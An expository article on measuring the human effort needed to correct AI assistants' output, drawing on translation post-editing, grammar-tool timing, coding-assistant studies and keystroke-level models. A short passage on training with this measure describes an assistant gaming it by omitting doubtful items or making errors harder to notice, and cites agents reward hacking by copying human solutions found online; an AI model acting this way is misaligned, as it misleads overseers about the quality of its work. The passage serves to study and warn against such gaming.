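# Measuring human correction effort as an objective for AI assistants

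## What correction effort is and why it might guide an assistant

Correction effort is the time, actions and mental strain it takes a person to turn an AI assistant's output into something they accept. It includes reading and checking as well as editing. Many translators already post-edit, which means they correct a machine's draft until it is fit for use, and translation researchers have long measured the effort this takes. People who ask an assistant for an email, a program or a summary now do the same kind of work. Some researchers therefore judge assistants by how much correction effort their output requires, and this measure could in principle also be used to train them.

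An assistant might read a meeting transcript and list the action items, with who promised to do what and by when. The user deletes items that nobody agreed to, adds missing ones, corrects names or dates, and sends the list to the team. An item that should not be on the list is a wrong item (a false positive, or error of commission), while one that should have been included is a missing item (a false negative, or omission). One such tool, the meeting-recap system in *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023), has users paste in a transcript and gives them a list of tasks with editable fields for the assignee and the deadline. Users can add, edit or delete entries, and can open a few lines of the transcript around each one to check it.

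### The four parts of the work

The user first has to read the list, which takes time even if every item is right. Next, they have to find the errors. They can check a wrong item against the transcript or their memory, but to notice a missing item, they have to remember the promise or go back through the meeting. Fixing the errors is the visible part of the work, and it means clicking to delete an item or typing a line with a name and a date. The last part comes after the list has gone out, when an uncorrected error can lead a colleague to spend an afternoon on a task nobody wanted or leave a client waiting for a quote that nobody is preparing.

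The time people spend reading an output and finding its errors is easy to underrate. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that checking an AI-generated literature review or data analysis is slow even when the work turns out to be sound. The length of the output is a poor guide to how long checking will take, which depends heavily on how well the person knows the subject and how much is at stake. *Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) timed eight professional editors on more than 17,000 sentence corrections, some of them starting from the output of a grammar tool. Rewording and punctuation took the most time, but deciding whether a sentence needed correcting also added a good deal. The finding about deciding is inferred from a statistical model, because the timer recorded only one total per sentence, covering both reading and typing.

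Two quantities follow from this division. Measured effort is the part of correction effort that a log or stopwatch records, such as the seconds between opening the list and sending it, or the number of edits. Full cost adds what happens later:

full cost = measured effort + later harm of errors that nobody noticed

Even measured effort may fall on someone other than the user. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of software developers, 84.3% of frequent AI users reported that generative AI had not reduced the time code reviews take. One participant blamed teammates who hand over AI-written code without "paying close enough attention to the output". A log of only the teammate's work would include the time saved but leave out the extra time the reviewer spends, which offsets some of that saving.

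### Precision, recall and F1

The usual way to score a list of this kind leaves all of these costs out. Precision is the share of shown items that are right. Recall is the share of all right items that are shown. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so that an assistant cannot earn a high score by listing every sentence in the transcript:

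F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An equivalent formula uses plain counts, and makes it easier to see what F1 ignores:

F1 = 2 × right items shown ÷ (2 × right items shown + wrong items + missing items)

A wrong item adds as much to the sum as a missing one. Suppose a meeting produced six action items and two assistants each tried to list them.

| | Shown | Right | Wrong | Missing | Precision | Recall | F1 |
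|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 67% | 0.80 |
| Long list | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |

Both lists have an F1 of 0.80, but they can take different amounts of time to correct. Suppose, using invented but plausible times, that a user takes 4 seconds to read and judge an item, 2 seconds to delete a wrong one, and 30 seconds to write in a missing one. A user who catches everything needs 76 seconds for the short list (16 for reading, 60 for typing) and 42 seconds for the long one (36 for reading, 6 for deleting). If the user was not at the meeting and has to open the transcript for every item, judging might take 15 seconds instead of 4. The short list then takes 120 seconds and the long list 141, so the short list becomes the faster one to correct, although neither F1 score has changed. Grammar-correction researchers favour a weighted version of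 F1 that counts precision more heavily than recall, but the weight is a convention and is not based on how much effort a particular user needs to fix each kind of error.

### From producing to evaluating

Checking has become a large part of what people do with these tools. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of this, comparing studies of programmers, writers and designers with decades of research on automation in cockpits and control rooms. The title echoes a 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", in which Bainbridge argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on its human operator. After cockpits were automated, pilots had at least as much to do, and they spent more of their time supervising the equipment and trying to understand it. Simkute and colleagues saw the same "production-to-evaluation shift"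 among users of generative AI. Some programmers likened work with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, to proofreading. In one experiment the review describes, people using Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than people using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish.

The review gathered evidence that the shift happens but did not measure its size. Vella and Blincoe (2026) tried to measure it in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* by questioning professional software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. In the second round, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an assistant. Reviewing code was the only one of six tasks with an average rating above "about the same". Vella and Blincoe also subtracted each engineer's average rating for designing, writing and refactoring from their average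 for reviewing, testing and debugging. Among the 88 engineers they could compare across both rounds, this difference rose from 0.26 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, a statistically significant move towards verification, although neither group of tasks changed significantly by itself.

These are people's impressions of their own time, which can be badly wrong. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had lengthened it by 19%. The researchers also labelled screen recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds, and analysed 84 hours of them. With AI allowed, developers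 spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time prompting, waiting and reviewing. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time. The slowdown figure is out of date. METR (2026) thought it likely that developers were gaining more speed from AI by early 2026, though its follow-up data were too weak to show how much. Screen recordings are still a better model than a questionnaire for measuring how AI changes the way developers spend their time.

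Something similar happens with prose. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré et al., 2026) analysed logs of 1,291 sessions in which people wrote a short opinion piece, some with suggestions from a GPT-3-based model and some without. Those with suggestions took about 31% of their text from the model but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds against 269. The paper conservatively estimates that they spent at least 37 of those seconds evaluating suggestions. A current model would probably suggest better sentences, but the writer would still have to read them.

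### The case for counting the work

An assistant can score well on accuracy and still leave people a lot to correct. METR's *Research Update* (2025) roughly estimated this work in minutes. METR gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. Reviewers then read 15 of its submissions and found none that the projects could have accepted unchanged, because of problems such as thin testing, poor documentation and formatting faults. The four submissions that had passed every test still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time people had taken to do such tasks from scratch. That figure is no more than an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it covers only four submissions and comes from people who had not written the original code.

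Newer models have not closed the gap. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects judged code from models up to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, on tasks from a benchmark that scores code by running tests. The trade publication LeadDev reported that the maintainers would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the AI submissions that passed the tests, depending on the model. They also rejected 32% of the human-written solutions slipped in among them, so some of the gap reflects the maintainers' ordinary strictness. A rejection also doesn't show whether the repair would take two minutes or two hours, which is what a user wants to know.

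Accuracy scores can fall even when the work improves. When the editors in the grammar study corrected the output of a tool called GECToR, its score on a standard benchmark dropped from 64.9 to 51.6. Vadehra and colleagues attribute the drop to rewordings missing from the benchmark's reference answers.

Corrections also arise from ordinary use, so nobody has to pay annotators to produce them. The designers of the meeting-recap system added its edit and delete functions partly to explore whether such actions could serve as training data. Usage logs can also reveal habits that people don't notice. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), half of the developers surveyed believed that AI had not changed how often they edited their code, but the logs showed deletions rising by about 102 a month among AI users and 7.6 among non-users. Deletions include changes to developers' own code as well as fixes to the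 AI's, so counting them gives at best a rough measure of correction effort.

Correction effort can also be measured in seconds, which makes it comparable across tasks. An F1 of 0.80 on action items can't be compared directly with a score for translation or grammar, and neither can HTER, the translation researchers' count of edits per word. The editors in the grammar study needed about 31 seconds for a sentence without a tool's help and about 27 after a tool's first pass, a saving of 12 to 14%, which can be compared with the 7.5% in the essay experiment. Task models such as GOMS also use seconds to predict how long a skilled user needs for a sequence of small actions. Managers can use the same unit. A survey by Workday, a vendor of business software, found that nearly 40% of the time that workers save with AI goes on rework such as rewriting and fact-checking, according to Semafor's *Time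 well spent?* (2026). Seconds are still not perfectly interchangeable, because a minute of close checking tires people more than a minute of deleting, and some people's time costs far more than others'.

### Ranking systems and training them

The main objection is that people spend no effort on errors they do not notice. A user who has forgotten the two tasks missing from the short list would read its four correct items in 16 seconds and press send. This case takes the least measured effort of any worked out above, yet two tasks go undone. Such lapses are not rare. Of about 200 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code from AI agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code. Simkute and colleagues cite programmers who skimmed generated code and in some cases missed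 errors. Low measured effort may therefore result from a good list or a careless check, and a log of seconds and clicks looks much the same in either case.

How serious this is depends on how developers use the number. In an evaluation, they run two assistants on the same meetings, time the users' corrections, and rank the assistant that leaves less work higher. The evaluation doesn't change either assistant. If both lists contain about the same amount of unnoticed harm, the totals are too low but the ranking still holds.

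When correction effort is a training objective, developers change the assistant over many rounds to lower measured effort. Measured effort falls when the assistant makes fewer errors, but also when its errors become harder to see, and the objective rewards both equally. For action items, the assistant can easily lower measured effort by dropping every doubtful entry. Each omission spares the user some reading and perhaps a deletion, and it adds to the log only if the user remembers the task and types it in. An evaluation has to be accurate only for the lists that existing assistants produce, while a training objective has to remain accurate for lists nobody has seen yet. Training steers the assistant towards the lists that score best, including those that score well only because measured effort doesn't reflect the full burden on the user.

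METR gave a similar warning about test-based scores. Pushing systems to score higher may encourage reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task properly, and may not make people correspondingly more productive. In METR's own small study, the researchers threw out several runs in which the agent had found the human developers' solution online. They noticed because they were checking the submissions by hand, which nobody can do for every output of a training process.

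## Recording correction effort, with lessons from translation post-editing

Judging or training an assistant by correction effort requires a way to record that effort, and translation researchers have the most practice at this. Many of them follow Hans Krings, who in *Repairing Texts* (2001) divided the effort of post-editing into three kinds. Temporal effort is the time the work takes. Technical effort is the deleting, inserting and reordering of words. Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to recognise a fault and decide how to fix it. A user who changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in a list of action items presses only a few keys, but first has to suspect that the date is wrong and may then spend a minute checking the meeting transcript.

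### Timers, keystroke logs and pauses

A timer records temporal effort. Editing software usually starts one when the editor opens a sentence and stops it when they leave, and researchers divide the result by the number of words to compare long sentences with short ones. The timer also counts interruptions, such as phone calls. In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) dealt with this partly by asking their 18 professional translators not to start thinking about a sentence before opening it, and not to leave one open while doing something else. The translators knew that the clock ran only while a sentence had a yellow background.

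Keystroke logs record technical effort. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma, 2021) sorted translators' keystrokes by purpose. When translators worked from scratch, 77% of their keystrokes entered new text. When they post-edited, more than half moved the cursor or deleted something. Comparing the draft with the final text would show little of this work. Keystroke logs don't capture edits made with the mouse, which some people use for much of their editing.

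Góis and Martins (2019), in *Translator2Vec*, kept a fuller log of 66,268 sessions at Unbabel, a translation company. They turned the logged events into a sequence of actions, such as replacing a word, deleting a block, jumping back five words, clicking, or waiting seven seconds. In one of their examples, an editor had to change "se traduira par" to "traduit" in a French customer-service email. The session lasted about 34 seconds, and the editor changed nothing for the first 23.

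Nobody can observe cognitive effort directly, so researchers infer it. The easiest sign to record is a pause, usually a gap of more than a second between two keystrokes. Eye trackers measure how often and how long the editor's gaze rests on the text, and researchers assume that more and longer rests mean more effort. Some researchers ask editors to think aloud.

Pauses are an ambiguous sign of effort. In the English-Hindi study, post-editing cut the number of pauses per sentence from 31 to 12, but the average pause became about 12% longer, though this increase was not statistically significant. Part of the drop must come from typing less, since fewer keystrokes leave fewer gaps to count. Translators waited about 35 seconds before the first keystroke when working from scratch and 37 with a draft on the screen, so the draft apparently did not help them start sooner.

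Ratings are even easier to collect, but they record people's impressions. After the DivEMT experiment, 4 of the 18 translators rated post-editing as slower than translating from scratch, although the logs showed productivity gains for all of them. Sarti and colleagues suspect that a few very bad sentences shaped these impressions more than the average sentence did. A questionnaire may not cover effort at all. In *The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context* (2026), participants rated whether literary translations by ChatGPT need human post-editing. They agreed strongly that novels do, with a mean rating of 4.00, but this rating doesn't measure how long the editing would take.

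### Counting edits with HTER

The usual summary of technical effort is HTER, or human-targeted translation edit rate, which Snover, Dorr and colleagues introduced in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (2006). HTER is "targeted" because it compares a draft with a corrected version of that same draft. Ordinary translation scores compare the draft with an independently written translation, which may differ from it in many harmless ways.

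HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + moves) ÷ words in the corrected version

Suppose an assistant writes "Priya will also send on Friday the new budget to Marta" and the user changes it to "Priya will send the revised budget to Marta on Friday". The user has deleted "also", replaced "new" with "revised" and moved "on Friday" to the end. HTER counts moving a block of adjacent words as one edit, whatever its length, so the user made three edits. Dividing by the ten words in the corrected sentence gives a score of 0.30. An edit distance that does not allow moves would count moving "on Friday" as two deletions and two insertions, for six edits in total and a score of 0.60. Scores from different versions of the formula are therefore not comparable.

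HTER comes from the two texts alone. The software looks for a small set of edits that would turn one into the other, whatever the person actually did in between. Now take two drafts that each need a single change:

- "Priya will send the revised budjet to Marta on Friday" has a spelling mistake.
- "Priya will send the revised budget to Marta on Thursday" has the wrong day.

Both corrections replace one word in ten, so each has an HTER of 0.10. The spelling mistake takes a second or two to see and fix. To correct the day, the user has to suspect that it is wrong, open the transcript, find the right passage and perhaps read around it to see whether the team changed the date later. If the user does this and finds that the day was right, the HTER is zero.

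HTER is also a poor measure of how serious an error is. Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating post-editing effort*, give the example of a product review that should read "Do not buy this product" but was machine-translated without the "not". Inserting one word fixes it, but the uncorrected version would have told readers to buy the product. They contrast it with a clumsy sentence about battery life that readers can easily follow but that needs at least five edits before publication.

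Two Dutch translations of the same sentence in the DivEMT data show how much a sentence's score can depend on the editor. The English source was "Inland waterways can be a good theme to base a holiday around." One post-editor made a single edit to one system's draft, a new verb, for an HTER of 1 ÷ 12, or 0.08. Another post-editor shortened a different system's draft to six words meaning that inland waters can be a good holiday destination. That took nine edits, for an HTER of 9 ÷ 6, or 1.5. The heavily edited draft came from Google Translate, which was the better of the two systems on average.

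### What post-editing saves

DivEMT compared the two systems under controlled conditions. Three translators per language worked from English into Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese, all on the same 112 short documents from Wikipedia's sister projects. Each document appeared with no draft, with a draft from Google Translate as of October 2021, and with a draft from mBART-50, an open multilingual model. The table converts the study's median speeds into seconds per source word. The gain is the median increase in speed over working from scratch. Sarti and colleagues calculated it separately, so it cannot be derived exactly from the times beside it.

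| Target language | From scratch (s/word) | Google draft (s/word) | mBART draft (s/word) | Gain, Google | Gain, mBART | HTER, Google / mBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 84% | 10% | low / middle |
| Dutch | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 119% | 61% | low / low |
| Italian | 6.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 96% | 95% | low / low |
| Turkish | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 34% | 12% | low / middle |
| Ukrainian | 7.5 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 71% | 14% | highest / highest |
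| Vietnamese | 5.9 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 32% | 23% | second highest / middle |

Post-editing was faster in every language, but the gain ranged from 10% to 119%. Edit rates explain only some of this variation. Google's Turkish and Dutch drafts both needed few edits, yet the gain was 34% in Turkish and 119% in Dutch. Ukrainian translators gained 71%, even though their drafts were the most heavily edited of all. With only three people per language, the differences between languages are partly differences between individuals. The study also did not check the quality of the finished translations, so its times measure only effort.

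In the English-Hindi study, ten professional translators worked on 200 sentences from news articles, alternating between blocks with a draft and blocks without one. The drafts came from a neural system trained on 2021 data. Post-editing raised the average speed from 359 to 979 words an hour, which cut the time for the same text by 63%. Keystrokes per source character fell by 59%, from 1.33 to 0.54. The study also included a small quality check, in which five judges compared 47 pairs of translations. They slightly preferred the post-edited ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

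Experiments like these use short texts and unfamiliar software. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, instead used a translation company's records, which covered 90 million words by 879 linguists in 11 language pairs between January 2019 and June 2021. Post-editing was 66% faster on average. It was 130% faster from English to French but 7% slower from English to Swedish, although post-editors had by then worked through more than a million Swedish words. Project managers had decided which texts suited post-editing, so some of the average gain may come from easier texts.

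Terribile's records also show how a few bad measurements can reverse a result. English-to-Polish post-editing looked faster than translation from scratch until she removed the extreme values, after which it was slightly slower. One post-editor supposedly worked at 9,721 words an hour while changing almost a fifth of the text. That speed is close to the limit for someone who reads the source and the draft and changes nothing.

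The systems in all these studies are old, and none was a large language model (LLM). The drafts in *QE4PE*, a 2025 experiment described below, also came from a dedicated translation model. More recent work uses LLMs in the workflow. *CHORUS* (2026), for example, combines LLM revision and specialised agents with oversight by a professional translator. If LLM drafts contain fewer plain mistakes, reading and checking probably take up a larger share of the time, and a count of edits will then be an even poorer measure of total time. The absolute gains in the table may well be out of date, but the measurement problems are the same for any kind of draft.

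### How well edits predict time

Some translation companies use edit distance to estimate productivity or decide what to pay, so it matters whether it tracks the time people spend. Ahsan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between HTER and editing time, which means that a linear relationship with HTER accounts for about 29% of the variation in time. HTER correlated more strongly with keystrokes (0.70) and less strongly with the number of pauses (0.49), as expected of a measure based on edits. Terribile concluded from her much larger dataset that edit distance doesn't correlate strongly with speed and can't be used as a substitute for measuring productivity. Earlier small studies had reported both strong and weak correlations.

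Scarton and colleagues tested several alternatives on the same sentences. Five professional translators each post-edited all 1,047 segments, which came from 41 English-to-Spanish systems entered in competitions between 2008 and 2012. The researchers ranked the segments by editing time per word, then used rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, to find which other measure produced the most similar ranking.

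| Measure | Rank correlation with editing time |
|---|---|
| Keystrokes per character | 0.76 |
| HTER | 0.69 |
| Crowd workers' ratings of how well the meaning came across | 0.52 |
| Standard scores against an independent translation | 0.30 to 0.35 |

On this evidence, a record of what people did to the draft predicts editing time much better than a comparison with somebody else's finished answer. Its advantage over ratings is less certain, because keystrokes and editing time come from the same person in the same session, so a thorough editor or a confusing sentence raises both. When Scarton and colleagues used one translator's HTER to predict the average time of the other four, the correlation dropped to between 0.45 and 0.62, about the same as for the crowd ratings. One translator's editing time predicted the others' times only slightly better, at 0.58 to 0.63. Much of what a single log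 records is therefore specific to the person who made it.

### Differences between editors

The English-Hindi translators show how large these differences can be. One gained 411% in speed from the drafts, while another lost 7%. The translator who lost time changed something in every draft, and the two who gained more than 400% left 20% and 25% of the drafts untouched. Ahsan and colleagues excluded a tenth translator, who accepted 68% of the drafts unchanged. Their decision is understandable, but that translator may simply have been satisfied with the drafts.

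Editors can also differ in speed and working style without one being more careful. In DivEMT, the slowest Dutch translator took about 2.5 times as long as the fastest, after a statistical adjustment for the sentence and the type of draft. Góis and Martins noticed that some editors wait a long time before starting and then seldom jump back, while others start early and move back and forth. For French, their predictions of editing time from the source text and the draft had a correlation of only 0.18 with the real times. Adding a summary of how the editor had worked in earlier sessions raised the correlation to 0.48. For German, it rose from 0.24 to 0.39.

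If one person corrects assistant A's lists and another corrects assistant B's, a difference in time may come from the editors rather than the assistants. The simplest remedy is for each editor to work in every condition. No editor should see the same text twice, because the second attempt benefits from the first. One editor therefore gets the first document from A and the second from B, and another gets the first from B and the second from A. DivEMT and the English-Hindi study used such a rotation, and varied the order so that practice and tiredness would not favour one condition.

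The researchers then fitted a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that gives each editor and each sentence an adjustment of its own. In words, the model looks like this:

log(time) = baseline + effect of the draft + effect of sentence length + this editor's usual pace + this sentence's difficulty + unexplained remainder

Taking the logarithm of the times keeps a few very long ones from dominating and lets each effect be read as a percentage change. In the DivEMT model, the estimated effect of a Google draft for Ukrainian is −0.49. Since e^−0.49 is about 0.61, a translator would need about 39% less time with the draft, whether that translator is fast or slow. Ahsan and colleagues also let the effect of the draft vary between editors, which makes sense where some people gain far more than others.

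When each editor can't work in every condition, a study can balance its groups by editing speed. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) did this to test whether highlighting suspected errors helps post-editors. Each of the 24 main participants kept the same kind of highlighting throughout the main task. The researchers first timed everyone on a common warm-up task, then spread fast, average and slow editors evenly over the groups. The editors' speed ranking stayed largely the same whatever highlighting they had. A model of editing time explained 93% of the variation when it included the identity of the translator and the sentence, and 41% when it did not.

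Highlighting also changed how much people edited. With the same machine drafts, Italian translators changed about 5% of the text without highlights and 12 to 16% with them. Dutch translators changed less with highlights, around 10% compared with 14% without. Each group had only three translators per language, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a comparison of two assistants may partly measure the interface unless their output is presented in the same one.

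The choice of unit also matters. In Terribile's data, post-editing speed varied more than the speed of translation from scratch when measured in words per hour, but less when measured in hours per thousand words. Going from 250 to 500 words an hour saves two hours on a thousand words, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 saves only half an hour, although it looks like the larger improvement. Time per word or per item is the safer unit for correction effort because it adds up to the time a person spends.

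### Estimating time for grammar tools

Timing people is expensive, so Vadehra and colleagues built the PEET scorer ("post-editing effort in time"), a formula that estimates correction time from the edits. They based it on the timed grammar corrections already mentioned, which cover three versions of each of 5,789 sentences: the original and the output of two tools. A different editor corrected each version and was told to make only minimal changes. After dropping corrections that took more than 250 seconds and merging duplicates, the researchers had 14,112 examples and trained the scorer on 80% of them.

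The main version of the scorer is a linear regression. It compares the tool's output with the corrected sentence, counts the edits of each type, such as spelling, punctuation, prepositions or rewording, and multiplies each count by a weight. It also uses the length of the sentence, the number of edited words and whether the sentence was already correct. Its estimates correlate at about 0.57 with the real times and are off by 19 seconds on average, which is a large error when the average sentence takes around 30 seconds. Larger neural models did no better. The scorer is of little use for a single sentence, but its overestimates and underestimates should partly cancel out over thousands. It doesn't account for who is editing, which may be one reason for its limited accuracy.

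Unlike an accuracy score such as F1, PEET gives rewording far more weight than spelling, so it can distinguish between two tools with the same accuracy. Vadehra and colleagues compared its rankings with earlier rankings by human judges, and the results were mixed. For one set of six tools, the rankings were almost identical. In a comparison of 15 sets of corrections, the judges ranked GPT-3.5 second, but PEET ranked it fourteenth, with an estimated 26.0 seconds of editing per sentence, compared with 24.5 seconds for the uncorrected sentences. In PEET's ranking of 12 tools from a 2014 competition, the uncorrected text came first.

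PEET's rankings favored doing nothing, which is clearly wrong, mainly because of the texts used to produce them. Nobody had post-edited the output of the ranked tools, so the researchers compared it with existing reference corrections. GPT-3.5 rewords freely, and PEET counted each harmless rewording as something an editor would have to change back, though a real editor would have left most of them alone. The researchers recommend having people post-edit a tool's own output first, then applying the scorer to the result. Likewise, the time estimate for an assistant's action items should start from the user's edits to that list, not from its distance to a reference answer.

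### What to log

A useful record starts with the exact draft the person saw and the exact version they accepted. In a workflow like that of *CHORUS*, where one model may revise another's text, edits between machine versions cost the user nothing, and only the last version before the user opened it should serve as the draft. Between the two versions, the software should store:

- the time of each change, with the text before and after it
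- when the user opens or leaves the list, the transcript and any other source they check
- the condition, the position of the task in the session and a code for the user
- how the task ended, for example with the user sending the list, giving up or deleting the draft and starting again

The code for the user lets an analyst adjust for individual pace, but it doesn't make the log anonymous. Góis and Martins used only the action sequences to identify which of seven German editors had done a task, and they were right 84% of the time. Such logs therefore need the same protection as other personal data, especially where an employer could use them to rank staff.

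Here is an invented log of someone correcting five action items:

| Clock | What the user does | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Opens the list | Start of reading |
| 0:21 | Opens the transcript next to item 3 | Checking |
| 1:05 | Changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in item 3 | Correction |
| 1:14 | Changes "send" to "email" in item 4 | Trial edit |
| 1:20 | Changes "email" back to "send" | Change of mind |
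| 1:31 | Changes "the budget" to "our budget" in item 4 | Matter of taste |
| 3:50 | Moves the deadline in item 5 from Friday to Monday, because a colleague has just asked for more time | New information |
| 3:58 | Sends the list | End |

The user made five changes. Three survive in the final text, and only one corrected an error by the assistant. HTER would count all three surviving edits the same way.

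### Idle time

The log above runs for 238 seconds, including 139 seconds of continuous inactivity. Conventions differ on whether to count such a gap. Terribile's company deleted pauses longer than two minutes, which would leave 99 seconds here. *QE4PE* removed only pauses longer than five minutes, which would leave all 238. Other researchers limited the total time per item. The limit was 250 seconds per sentence in the grammar study and 45 minutes in DivEMT, to allow for long searches.

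Each rule can remove real work. Terribile points out that the two-minute rule also cut out research and reading of briefing documents that took longer than two minutes. A time limit on the whole item tends to discard the hardest cases, which would make an assistant whose output sometimes takes ten minutes to correct look better than it is. It is better to keep the raw log and use signs of what the person was doing to tell work from breaks. Time with the transcript open counts as checking, even if nobody touches the keyboard, while time in an unrelated window counts as a break. A pause button also helps if people remember to press it.

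Some silent gaps still can't be classified. Analysts should choose a cutoff before they see which assistant it favours, report how much time and how many items it removes, and repeat the comparison with a shorter and a longer cutoff. Sarti and colleagues were able to report that their findings did not depend on the five-minute rule. If the ranking of two assistants changes with the cutoff, the data don't support ranking them.

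### Which edits count as corrections

People often change drafts for reasons other than errors, and an assistant that learned from every change would learn to treat some acceptable text as wrong. The time spent on such changes still counts as correction effort if the user would not accept the result without them. It is best to record both the total correction time and whether each edit fixed a fault in the draft.

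Changes of mind are the easiest to find, because an edit that the user later reverses appears in the action log but not in the comparison of draft and final text. Changes that follow from new information look exactly like corrections in both. They differ from corrections in that the draft was right given the information the assistant had at the time. In the example, the assistant correctly took the Friday deadline from the transcript, and the colleague's message later changed it. The software can ask the user for a reason with one click ("wrong", "missing", "things have changed", "I prefer it this way"), but only for a sample of edits, because answering takes effort.

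Taste is harder to account for, since editors often disagree about whether something is wrong. Vadehra and colleagues cite an experiment in which three people marked 200 English sentences as correct or incorrect. The agreement scores for the three pairs were 0.40, 0.23 and 0.16, where 1 is full agreement. Instructions help somewhat. The grammar editors were told to make minimal changes and avoid rephrasing, while the DivEMT translators aimed for publishable quality, and the same draft would probably need less work under the first instruction than the second. Everyone in a comparison should therefore work to the same standard.

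Having several people edit the same draft can then help separate likely errors from preferences. Before the main experiment in *QE4PE*, three professionals per language independently post-edited the same drafts. The researchers marked a passage as a major error if all three had changed it and as a minor one if two had. An edit that only one person makes is more likely to be a preference, but it could also fix an error that the other two overlooked, so somebody should check a sample of these edits against the source before discarding them. For action items, two people who were at the meeting could independently edit the same few dozen lists as the users, to estimate roughly what share of ordinary users' edits are corrections.

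Unnecessary edits need a different check, because several editors may share the same habit. An analyst can show judges the passage before and after the edit, without saying which is which, and let them call it a tie. Many ties suggest that the editing made little difference. The analyst can also slip in some drafts that careful people have already corrected. The changes users make to those drafts give a baseline for how much they edit when there is little left to fix, which the analyst can compare with the amount of editing each assistant's drafts receive.

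## Predicting correction time from a list of small actions

A log can measure correction effort only after someone has made the correction, but a designer choosing between two ways of adding a missing action item may want an estimate before building either. Researchers in human-computer interaction have made such estimates since the 1970s by breaking a task into small actions and adding up the time each one takes.

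### Corrections in red pen

The best-known models of this kind came out of research on correcting text. Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell studied people using early text editors at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Card (1978), in *Studies in the Psychology of Computer Text Editing Systems*, describes sessions in which four employees worked through an 11-page memo with 73 changes marked in red pen, while cameras and a keystroke log recorded them. He described their behaviour with four components, whose initials give GOMS its name:

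- A goal is something the person wants to achieve, such as making the next marked change.
- An operator is an elementary act, such as pressing a key, looking at the manuscript or choosing a command.
- A method is a learned procedure for reaching a goal.
- A selection rule predicts which method the person will use when several would work.

GOMS describes people who know a task so well that they recall what to do instead of working it out. Card's participants went through much the same cycle for each change. In one example, a skilled secretary spent 3.6 seconds looking at the manuscript, 4.2 seconds getting to the right line on the computer, 6.6 seconds altering the text and 0.5 seconds checking the result.

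She needed only 3.6 seconds at the manuscript because the changes were marked in red ink. The researchers had already decided what to change in the memo, so the model covers the time it takes to fix errors but not the time it takes to find them. Someone correcting an assistant's action items has to find the errors too, because nothing marks them.

### The keystroke-level model

The simplest GOMS model is the keystroke-level model (KLM), which Card, Moran and Newell published in 1980. *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) explains how to apply it. The analyst chooses a typical task, decides how a user would carry it out, and lists every keypress and mouse movement. The analyst then inserts any waits for the computer and pauses for thought, looks up a standard time for each entry, and adds up the times. The method doesn't require a working prototype.

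| Operator | What the user does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| K | Presses a key | 0.28 s |
| P | Points at something with the mouse | 1.1 s |
| Click | Presses and releases the mouse button | 0.2 s |
| H | Moves a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 s |
| M | Pauses for a routine thought | 1.2 s |
| W | Waits for the computer | depends on the system |

The time for K is for an average office worker who types 40 words a minute. It falls to 0.12 seconds for an expert typist and rises to 1.2 seconds for someone who doesn't know the keyboard. M stands for acts such as remembering a file name, finding a button on the screen or checking an entry before confirming it. Kieras considers choosing the number of Ms the hardest part of the method. He advises analysts to care more about following the same rules for every design they compare than about getting the number exactly right.

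Researchers still use these times, including for work with AI agents. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) covers agents that help engineers specify a design problem. It uses the KLM to estimate how long a user needs to review the settings an agent proposes. The reviewer in this estimate is a script that has the correct settings. It accepts the settings that are right, edits those that are wrong and rejects the extras, so it never misses an error. The paper describes its operator times as assumptions, not as measurements of its own users.

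### Correcting a list of action items

The same times give a rough estimate of how long each kind of correction to a list of action items takes. Kieras gives no time for reading prose, so the first row assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Task | Actions | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Read and judge a ten-word item | 2.4 s of reading + M | 3.6 s |
| Delete a wrong item | P + click | 1.3 s |
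| Change "Tuesday" to "Thursday" | P + two clicks + H + M + 9K + M | 6.8 s |
| Add a missing item of 50 characters | M + P + click + H + M + 50K + M | 19.3 s |

Deleting an item has no M of its own, because the user has already judged the item and the delete button is next to it. Adding an item has three Ms, because the user decides to add it, thinks of the wording and checks the result. The 3.6 seconds for reading and judging is probably the least reliable figure. It depends on an assumed reading speed, and Card found that when one mental act directly followed another, their times did not simply add up.

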